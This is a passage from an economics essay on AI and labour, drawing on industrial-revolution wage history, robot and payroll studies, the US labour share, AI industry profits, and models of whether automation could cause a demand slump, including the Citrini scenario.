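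The same rules apply to agreements about distribution. A company can promise part of its profits to the public, as in the Windfall Clause, without an agreement with a rival. If several companies agreed to keep prices high and give away the proceeds, they would be forming a cartel, and their customers would be paying for the donations. A pact between employers to limit automation would also be legally risky, because it would keep costs and prices up. European law is a little more flexible. It can permit an agreement that brings technical or economic progress if consumers get "a fair share" of the benefit, the restriction is necessary and real competition remains.

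### What makes an agreement hold

Agreements are more likely to last when they have few parties, each party can see what the others do, cheating is penalized, and everyone gains from staying in. Agreements on capital taxes and agreements on the pace of AI development tend to meet different conditions from this list.

| | Taxing capital | Pacing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Poor: 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD deal | Good: a handful of American companies, plus their Chinese rivals |
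| Visible conduct | Good for tax rates, poor for subsidies and credits | Good for releases, poor for training and internal use |
| Penalties | Good for most groups, weak for American ones | None in the voluntary accord; strong if a bill passes |
| Gains for each | Mixed: high-tax countries gain revenue, havens may lose investment | Mixed: everyone gains safety, but the leader gives up time |

The large number of countries is less of a problem for the minimum tax because participants can collect the tax that an outsider doesn't, whereas outsiders would gain the most from a pact on layoffs. The tax's main weakness is that the United States was powerful enough to obtain an exemption. An agreement to pace AI development would involve few parties, but compliance would be much harder to verify. A company can train a model for months without announcing it, so embedded evaluators matter more to such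 an agreement than any promise. China is the hardest case. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while using export controls to keep it behind on chips, which gives it less reason to accept limits.

A licence could supply the missing penalty in both cases. A company that needs permission to sell a model has to accept the conditions, which could include a windfall payment as well as safety tests. Moving its data centres would not exempt it, because the conditions would apply to sales. But only places with many customers, such as the United States or the European Union, could impose such conditions. Kenya could refuse a licence too, but an AI company would lose little by leaving, so Kenya's share would depend on what the governments of larger markets chose to pass on.

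## Who has gained from automation so far

Over the long run, history supports the defenders of competition. Machines now do most of the farm and craft work that people did in 1750, and wages in industrial countries are many times higher than they were then. But workers in the first trades to mechanise often waited decades for a gain, and some died poorer than they had started. How long that wait lasted and why it ended matter more to policymakers now than the gains a century later.

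### British wages from 1760 to 1900

The best-known figures on the wait come from *Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009). He compared output per worker in Britain with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The table gives his annual growth rates.

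| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

He estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its earlier level around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%.

Other historians think wages lagged behind output by less. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output and Allen's cost-of-living index. He finds that output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840 and the real wage by 18%. Gregory Clark puts the rise in wages at 46.5%, which would mean that workers did not fall behind at all. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, used the pay of people hired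 by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year a day labourer worked, and their series rises by 35%. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative to the older wage data. The size of the gap is still disputed, but even in Clark's series wages hardly rose before the 1810s.

Crafts also disputes that the labour share fell. Suppose a mill pays a worker a pound a week, and the price of cloth halves while the price of bread stays the same. Her wage buys no more bread, but it has doubled when measured in cloth, which is what counts in the mill's accounts. By 1850, British pay measured in the goods that Britain produced was 65% higher than in 1780, while output per worker was 54% higher. On this measure the labour share rose a little, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen puts it at 44% in 1860. Profits still grew as a share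 of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

If Crafts is right, competition between mills cut the price of cloth, as defenders of competition expect. But lower prices spread the gains only to people who buy the product, and many of the buyers lived abroad. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840. British workers also spent far more on food than on cloth.

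The population also grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as in the previous seventy years. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut wages by about a quarter, so the new technology may have kept wages from falling rather than caused them to stagnate.

### What happened to the weavers

In the cotton trade, mechanisation first helped and then ruined the same people, a pattern that national averages do not show. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers, who still worked at home on hand looms. Many displaced spinners took up weaving, and in the best years a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for four days' work a week.

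Then weaving moved into factories too. Hand-loom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers' wages stayed at about 120 pence from 1806 to 1820, while prices rose slightly. Cotton was one of the fastest-growing industries in the world, yet cotton workers' average real wage roughly halved in those fourteen years.

The power loom can't explain all of the fall in hand weavers' pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and some 240,000 people still wove by hand. Piece rates in Bolton had been falling since 1800, when factories did almost no weaving. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept entering the trade and probably drove down pay before the machines did. The power loom then removed any chance that pay would recover.

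Few weavers left the trade. Some disliked factory discipline, but they also had few other jobs to go to, because factories hired women and children at lower pay and no other local industry was growing fast enough. Caselli and Manning's result that everyone gains depends on workers being able to change occupation, which was hard for the weavers.

### What ended the lag

Allen attributes the eventual recovery of wages to the accumulation of capital. The new technology raised demand for machines and buildings faster than savings could finance them, so profits rose. Owners saved part of those profits, and by the middle of the century their investment had caught up with the demand. His figures imply that capital per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830 and by about 1% a year over the next thirty years. In the earlier worked example, wages took 16 years to recover with capital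 growing at 5% a year, so it is unsurprising that they took much longer in Britain.

Allen estimates that the return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the 1850s and stayed there until the First World War. This supports Moll and colleagues, who doubt that the return always goes back to its old level. Wages nevertheless grew quickly after 1860, so a lasting rise in the return did not prevent workers from gaining.

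Acemoglu and Johnson instead stress new tasks and political power. Railways and heavy industry created jobs in engineering, repair and clerical work, starting in the 1830s and on a large scale after 1850. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, but as these jobs spread, workers gained the right to vote and to bargain together.

The order of events helps separate these explanations. Wages began to grow in the 1830s. Parliament had lifted its ban on unions in 1824 but gave them a secure legal position only in 1871. It extended the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867 and in the countryside in 1884, and made school compulsory in 1880. The reforms from 1867 onward came too late to have started the growth in wages, which probably began because of capital and new work. But wages grew more slowly than output until about 1860, and grew faster than output only in the decades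 of those reforms. Cheap American grain also arrived in those decades, and it would have raised real wages under any political system.

### Robots, new work and layoffs since 1980

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, which differed in how much they relied on carmaking and other industries that were buying robots. A local boom or slump could affect both wages and robot purchases, so they predicted each area's robots from what the same industries were buying in Europe. After allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods to other regions, they found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers in that period, so the national loss was small, though it was much larger in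 areas that depended on carmaking.

In Germany, which had far more robots, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment. Robots reduced factory jobs, but business services added as many. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers and changed tasks, while young people found fewer factory openings.

Robots are a small part of automation. In a 2022 study that covered software and other machinery as well as robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70% of the change since 1980 in wage differences between groups of American workers to the automation of routine work. Relative wages fell for the groups that had specialised in such work, and some of them, including men who had not finished high school, now earn less after inflation than in 1980.

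New occupations have offset some of the losses from automation. David Autor and three co-authors compared the job titles that the US Census Bureau has listed since 1940, and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. This shows that the amount of work for people is not fixed, though it doesn't measure how many jobs were added, because a new title can replace an old one. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, more of it has been either well-paid professional work or poorly paid personal services. Autor and his co-authors also compared patents with job descriptions. They found that inventions that replace workers have reduced employment more since 1980 than before, while inventions that make workers more useful have not created jobs any faster.

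An eventual national gain may not help a person who loses a job. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s, and found that their earnings were still about 25% lower five years later. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) added up such losses over twenty years for men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses are $70,000 and $140,000, so a strong job market helps laid-off workers about as much as a very generous severance payment.

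Most of those layoffs had causes other than automation. A Dutch study by James Bessen and colleagues looked at firms that invested heavily in automation. Over five years, their existing workers lost about a tenth of one year's pay on average, mainly because some left and spent time without work. The average is low because most people kept their jobs, so it is a poor guide to how much the others lost.

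### The American labour share

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the labour share in American business, excluding farms, fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Output per hour had to rise by about 17% to keep average hourly pay level despite that fall. It rose by more than half, so average hourly pay is at least a quarter higher than in 2000, measured in the prices of what businesses produce. American workers as a group have therefore gained in absolute terms, even though they receive a smaller share of output.

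The size of the relative loss depends on accounting decisions. Statisticians have to decide, for example, how much of a café owner's income is pay for her work and how much is profit. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that the statisticians' method for splitting such income accounted for about a third of the decline up to then. National accounts also now treat spending on software and research as investment, which raises measured output and capital income but not wages. Dongya Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that this change explains the whole long-run decline.

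The labour share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from income. If a business has income of 100, pays 60 in wages and needs 10 to replace worn-out equipment, the labour share is 60% before replacement costs and 67% after them. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so the official figure, which is calculated before replacement costs, will increasingly understate workers' share of the income that people can spend.

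Automation, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms would all lower the labour share, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show why it had fallen. Autor and Kausik's argument that a falling share can raise wages applies only when technology or capital causes the fall. Most of the fall since 2000 came before people began using chatbots at work.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

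The most discussed evidence on AI comes from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used monthly data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 is 19% less than 1.10). On data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

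Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms hired fewer young people, as German factories had done when they bought robots, but did not dismiss more of them than before. The decline is specific to occupations in which people mostly ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do a task for them. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the task themselves.

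Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 could also explain the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell behind.

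| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. Education explains half or more, and after adjusting for all three, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, language models may be good at exactly what graduates have learned from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect of AI itself. The data don't show which explanation is right. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, and exposed and unexposed occupations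 were already diverging at times before 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the decline without claiming that AI caused it.

Unlike the American payrolls, Danish data show who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings and hours had changed since then and ruled out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or thought they saved more than an hour a day.

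Early-career jobs in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots did not cut these jobs any more than other workplaces did. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least up to the end of 2024. But if firms hired less because they expected AI to improve, those that had not yet adopted it would also have hired less, and the comparison would not show the effect. The records also stop before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, while the American gap kept widening for another year and a half.

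Other American evidence suggests that young people have so far found work elsewhere. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used national survey data for June, July and August 2026 and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment.

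These results are compatible with the payroll data. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a warehouse or a clinic, employment falls in the exposed occupation and unemployment stays the same. Most likely, AI has made some occupations in the United States harder to enter without yet reducing the total number of jobs. These studies don't show whether the people it diverted earn less, which is the more important question. Both the American and the Danish researchers find that AI has barely affected pay for people in the exposed jobs, though Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth*, reports on research that suggests otherwise.

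### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show the effect of chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight had lower employment than the same quarter a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and then fell behind.

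Only 10.8% of call-centre workers in those countries who move to a new kind of job reach technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This matters for the market case because better jobs are being created there, but most people leaving call centres don't get them.

The decline is far from universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also finds overseas call centres growing. Part of the difference is that the Philippine figure includes software and back-office work. The decline also began in rich countries, where companies may be using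 AI for simple calls and sending the rest to cheaper workers abroad. If so, Filipino workers could gain for some years from the same change that puts American workers out of work.

### Where the money goes in the AI industry

The AI industry is another test of competition, because the number of rivals differs at each stage. Among companies that sell access to models, prices have fallen fast. Stanford's AI Index reports that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Customers don't necessarily spend less, because they switch to better models and use them more, but they get far more for their money.

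Users of AI tools appear to keep most of the benefit. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion for 82 million users over the whole of 2024. The leading AI companies had about $7 billion in US revenue from these tools that year. Even if all of it had been profit, they would have kept about 7% of the total value, the same as Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep at first. Stanford's AI Index put the benefit to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026. People may exaggerate in such surveys, and users don't receive any of this benefit as money.

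Low prices have left little profit for some sellers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute. One quarter's loss doesn't prove that competition has removed the profit for good, since Anthropic made an operating profit the quarter before and spends heavily on future models that might earn a great deal. But it could not simply pass its higher costs on to customers.

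The chipmaker Nvidia is in a very different position from the companies that sell AI models. Xinhua reports that Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter on revenue of $115.8 billion, a net profit margin of about 56%. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and customers can often switch between them in a day, but buyers of advanced chips have fewer alternatives. Much existing software runs best on Nvidia's products, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Caselli and Manning warned that the owner of a scarce input, such as a rare metal, could take gains that would otherwise go to workers, and chips are now such an input.

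How long this lasts depends on why the profit is so high. If factories can't make enough chips, the price will fall as they expand, and forcing it down earlier would only create a queue. If Nvidia's software keeps customers from leaving, expansion alone won't help, and competition authorities have a larger role. Google and Amazon already design their own chips, which is the kind of imitation that defenders of competition count on. In the meantime the profit goes to shareholders, and the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of all household-owned shares.

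Employees who use AI have gained less visibly. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and their pay did not change. Their employers may have gained from the extra work or passed the benefit on to customers. Competition among AI companies lowers the price of AI, but it raises an employee's pay only if other employers also compete to hire her.

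### Growth, taxes and unions changed together

Between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, American farms and factories automated rapidly, and wages grew about as fast as output per hour. Almost every side in the debate claims this period as evidence. Defenders of competition can cite its fast growth. Defenders of coordination can cite its unions, which about a third of employees belonged to in the mid-1950s, and a top income tax rate of 91% for most of that decade. Far more people were also finishing high school and going to college. By the late 1980s, growth had slowed, the share of employees in unions had halved and the top tax rate was 28%. Because so much changed in the same few decades, national averages cannot show how much each factor contributed.

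Comparisons within a country can isolate a single cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo's American towns all had the same federal taxes, and the German study of works councils compared plants under the same national laws. But such studies only measure how one group did relative to another. If robots make cars cheaper for everybody, or if fear of AI makes every firm hire more cautiously, both groups change together and the comparison doesn't detect it. Evidence that robots hurt Detroit therefore doesn't establish whether they helped the country as a whole.

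Britain between 1830 and 1860 is the closest case to a test of competition largely on its own. Unions were weak, few working people could vote, and the income tax reintroduced in 1842 did not reach ordinary workers or fund benefits for them. On Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86% a year, about three quarters as fast as output per worker. Competition and investment could evidently raise wages without much help, but the rise began about sixty years after the first cotton mills, too late for most of the weavers. Nobody can know how British wages would have grown after 1860 if workers had continued to lack the vote and strong unions.

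## Whether lost wages would reduce demand for everyone

Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms shrink their own market when they lay off workers. Whether this holds for a whole economy depends on what happens to the money employers save on wages.

### Where a lost wage goes

Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earned $50,000 with AI that costs $15,000. The AI company receives $15,000, and the firm's owners keep the other $35,000 unless competition forces them to pass it on to customers. The accounting reply to the claim that lost wages would reduce demand is that someone still has the full $50,000. Statisticians define national income so that everything an economy produces is income for someone, which means output cannot rise without someone receiving the proceeds.

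But the people who now have the money may spend less of it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas uses an example in which workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. If owners receive the $50,000 a worker used to earn, they spend $10,000 of it, while the worker would have spent $45,000. Consumption falls by $35,000 and saving rises by the same amount. If companies borrow those savings to build data centres, total spending stays the same. If nobody wants to borrow them, firms sell less and lay off more people, until incomes have fallen so far that saving matches investment again. The accounts balance in both cases, so the accounting reply doesn't rule out a slump.

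A slump would last only if the winners spent less than the losers did, and wages and prices adjusted too slowly for employers to quickly find it worthwhile to hire again. Interest rates would also have to stay too high to persuade firms to invest the extra savings.

Falk and Tsoukalas give a condition for the first of these in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Owners can make up for the lost sales only if they spend at least l/s of what they save, where l is the sector's lost sales per automated task and s is the saving. That share is half in the earlier example with seven firms and 129% in the example with two, which is impossible. But this calculation leaves out the money that goes to the AI company. When that money is included, those who receive the lost wage, including the AI company, need to spend 90% of it, as the workers did.

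Owners probably spend much less than that. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that another dollar of share value from AI profits adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. This is a fraction of wealth rather than of a year's income. If shares trade at twenty times annual profit, it is equivalent to 32 cents per dollar of profit.

### A slump or a boom

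All three conditions can hold in Fornaro and Wolf's model, which has the same production function as the earlier worked example. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners, roughly the richest tenth of households, enjoy holding wealth for its own sake and save more of each dollar as they get richer. Wages in dollars change slowly. AI then raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40% to 43% over a few years, so the labour share falls from 60% to 57%.

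The outcome depends on the central bank. The table shows the long-run results of the equations, with output indexed to 100 before the change.

| | Before | Interest rate stays the same | Interest rate falls as needed | Safe interest rate stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 | 102 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 | 44 |

If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by 7%, even though the economy could produce slightly more than before. Owners as a group gain nothing, because they receive a larger share of a smaller total. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, because firms that automate to increase their sales may end up selling less.

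Hourly pay does not have to fall in such a slump. In this example it rises by about 1%, while employment falls by about 13%. Better machines still raise the wage when the return on capital is fixed, as Simon and later Caselli and Manning found, but their models assume that everyone who wants a job at the going wage can find one.

If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the return on capital falls from 5.5% to about 4.7%, output eventually rises by 10%, and workers gain too. At first, the boom comes from firms investing in the machines. Workers spend less in the early years and more later, once the larger capital stock has raised their pay.

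Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they call their numbers highly speculative. For instance, they assume the new automation would raise potential output by 10%. Faster scientific progress could also raise demand, because owners and firms spend more when they expect rapid growth.

### Early inflation and rates that cannot fall

A central bank that aims for full employment would first have to tolerate inflation. In the first year, automation reduces the demand for labour more than it raises productivity, so employers will keep everyone on only if real wages fall by about 2%. Since firms seldom cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise by about 2% instead. If the central bank doesn't allow this, unemployment rises. Inflation is highest when automation displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly, which is the kind of automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo.

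This goes against the usual expectation that higher productivity lowers inflation. Kevin Warsh argued early in 2026, before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, that AI would do so. In the model, inflation does eventually drop slightly below its target, once firms have built enough machines.

The other obstacle appears after the investment boom ends, when workers' weaker spending matters more and interest rates have to fall to keep demand up. Investors accept a lower return on safe government bonds than on factories, and Fornaro and Wolf set the difference at 5 percentage points. With that gap, the safe rate starts at 0.5% and would have to fall slightly below zero. If it can't, output grows by only 2%, and workers end up poorer than they were before the new automation.

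This trap should be easier to avoid than the example suggests. Fornaro and Wolf assume that real interest rates cannot fall below zero. Central banks can hardly push nominal rates below zero, but if people expect 2% inflation, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2%. With a real floor of −2%, Fornaro and Wolf's equations produce a trap only if the labour share falls from 60% to about 50%.

### Subsidising jobs or taxing machines

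Fornaro and Wolf favour an employment subsidy because it helps with both obstacles. If the government pays 5% of the wage bill, an employer pays $19 of a $20 wage. Lower labour costs hold prices down, and funding the subsidy with a tax on owners moves money to people who spend it. A cheque to every worker would also raise demand but wouldn't reduce employers' costs. A cut in labour taxes works like the subsidy, though a government that depends on those taxes would have to replace the revenue.

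When the safe interest rate is stuck at zero, the model implies that a subsidy of only about 1% of wages would restore full employment and raise output from 102 to 109. A real subsidy would almost certainly do less, because the model assumes that workers spend every cent, firms invest more as soon as they expect higher sales, and owners pay a fixed tax that they can't avoid. If everyone already has a job, workers' extra spending forces the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms invest less.

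Unlike an automation tax, a small subsidy doesn't change how many tasks firms automate in the example, because machines do the newly automated tasks about a quarter more cheaply than people. A tax high enough to stop the new automation would prevent both the slump and the early inflation, but the country would forgo the 10% gain in output.

The two pairs of economists disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether anything can replace the workers' lost spending. In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, owners spend nothing in the sector and there is no investment or central bank, so demand can recover only if workers keep their jobs. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, lower interest rates lead firms to invest and owners to consume. As long as the central bank can keep total spending high enough for full employment, a layoff at one firm reduces some firms' sales but not total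 sales, so there is little for the tax to correct. The tax might still help workers who cannot borrow, which is Beraja and Zorzi's reason for it.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) brought the fear of a slump to a wide audience on 22 February 2026. The investment research firm presented it as a scenario, not a prediction, and wrote it as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, American unemployment is by then 10.2%, share prices have fallen 38% from their peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

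In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and use part of the savings to buy more AI, which lets them lay off more people. A typical company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Displaced professionals take poorly paid jobs and push down wages in those jobs too. Loans to software companies go bad, which damages the life insurers that financed them, and homeowners with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the scenario may have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index the day after it was published.

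Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, uses accounting to argue that "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's term for output that "never circulates through the real economy", does not exist. The typical company in Citrini's scenario spends $15 million less in total, and that money must go to its owners or customers. He also finds it contradictory that demand collapses while companies spend enormous sums on data centres. He is right about Ghost GDP, but the scenario also includes a recession in 2027, which accounting doesn't rule out because output and income can fall together.

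Albrecht also argues that falling prices limit the drop in demand, since people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. This is convincing for a single service, but less reliable when wages and prices fall throughout the economy, because debts stay the same. A family that earns $100,000 and owes $30,000 a year on its mortgage spends 30% of its income on the debt. If all wages and prices fall by 10%, the same payment takes a third of its income.

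Krugman accepts that people hurt by AI would spend less, but he expects others to spend more as prices fall. He thinks a recession is possible only if the losers are so indebted that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, and he finds no evidence of this. His condition is too narrow, because demand falls in Fornaro and Wolf's model even without debt, as owners save more. In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen denies that there is any problem. He argues that remarkable new products would tempt people to spend and that falling prices would make their savings worth more, though the rise in the value of savings helps only people who have them.

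Other critics question whether a slump is likely. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that without an explicit model nobody can tell why the economy crashes. He considers a financial crisis a vaguely plausible cause, but unlikely. Citadel Securities (2026), in *2026 global intelligence crisis*, argues that a lasting slump would require faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, unlimited growth in compute, almost no new investment and no response from governments. It adds that heavy use of AI would raise the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks.

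Automation could cause a slump without replacing nearly all workers. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a fall of three percentage points in the labour share is enough if the central bank does nothing. But central banks cut interest rates in recessions, so a lasting slump would take a much larger fall. The ten-point fall in the Citrini scenario would be roughly enough to exhaust ordinary rate cuts in Fornaro and Wolf's model. However, the American labour share took about 25 years to fall by nine points.

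### American demand in 2026

Demand in the United States looked strong in late 2026. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that purchases by American households and firms grew faster, at 5.8%, though forecasts for the fourth quarter put both figures at 2.9%. Warsh said in the Federal Reserve's *October 28, 2026 Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) that consumer spending was probably growing by more than 3% and business investment by about 10%.

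In September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate to between 3.75% and 4%, the first increase in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). Warsh put August inflation at about 3.6%, well above the 2% target, in the Federal Reserve's *September 16, 2026 Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). A central bank worried about weak demand would have cut rates, and the Federal Reserve still has room to cut them by nearly four percentage points.

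AI investment is an important source of this demand. Citadel Securities put it at $650 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. In Imas's example, moving 1% of GDP from workers to owners lowers consumption by 0.7% of GDP. AI investment on that scale could therefore offset a fall of about three percentage points in the labour share, though it offsets less when the money is spent on imported chips.

The support that AI investment and share prices give to demand could also disappear. Krugman notes that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. If AI investment halved, spending would fall by 1% of GDP. If share values also fell by $10 trillion, consumers would spend $160 billion less, another 0.5% of GDP, based on the estimate of 1.6 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth. For the next few years, an end to the AI boom is probably a greater threat to demand than wages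 lost to AI.

Jobs and pay were weaker than spending. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and had added an average of 71,000 a month over the year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%, because 178,000 people left the labour force. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, even 47,000 new jobs a month should keep unemployment from rising. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year to November, according to official figures relayed in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). If inflation stayed near its August level, real pay fell.

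The early phase of the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe also has strong productivity growth, high inflation and slow hiring. But American inflation had been above target for more than five years, since before AI could replace many workers, and energy prices were rising. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that automation was the cause.

National totals also don't show which households did the spending. Citrini Research claims that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. Moody's Analytics estimated about 49% in 2025, while the government's household survey suggests roughly a quarter. If this group spent 10% less, total consumer spending would fall by about 5% using the first two figures and 2.5% using the third. The group includes many of the office workers whom AI might replace, but also most large shareholders, so rising AI share prices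 may have supported its spending in 2026.

### Telling a shortage from unequal shares

A falling labour share does not show that demand is too low, because workers can receive a smaller share of total income even when firms sell everything they can make. Other figures are better evidence of whether demand is too low.

| | Too little demand | Unequal shares alone | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
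| Unemployment | High even in jobs AI can't do | Low overall | 4% |
| Inflation | Falling below target | Near target | About 3.6% in August |
| Central bank's interest rate | Near zero, yet hiring stays weak | Well above zero | 3.75–4% |
| Business investment | Falls along with consumption | Makes up for weak consumption | Growing by about 10% a year |

Jobs that AI can't do are an especially good place to look for a fall in total demand. If AI replaces accountants and total demand holds up, the money they used to earn pays for other things, so roofers and hairdressers as a group should have at least as much work as before. If roofers and hairdressers lose customers as accountants lose their jobs, total demand has probably fallen. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in the industries that lay off the most people, which would be stronger evidence if investment were falling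 too.

The response to lower interest rates is another test of whether the economy is short of demand. If a cut brings people back to work with little inflation, demand was too low. If prices rise instead and the displaced workers stay poor, more spending won't solve their problem. Even in Fornaro and Wolf's successful boom, workers' income rises by less than 5%, while owners' income rises by 18%.

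## Whether wages hold up if machines can do all work

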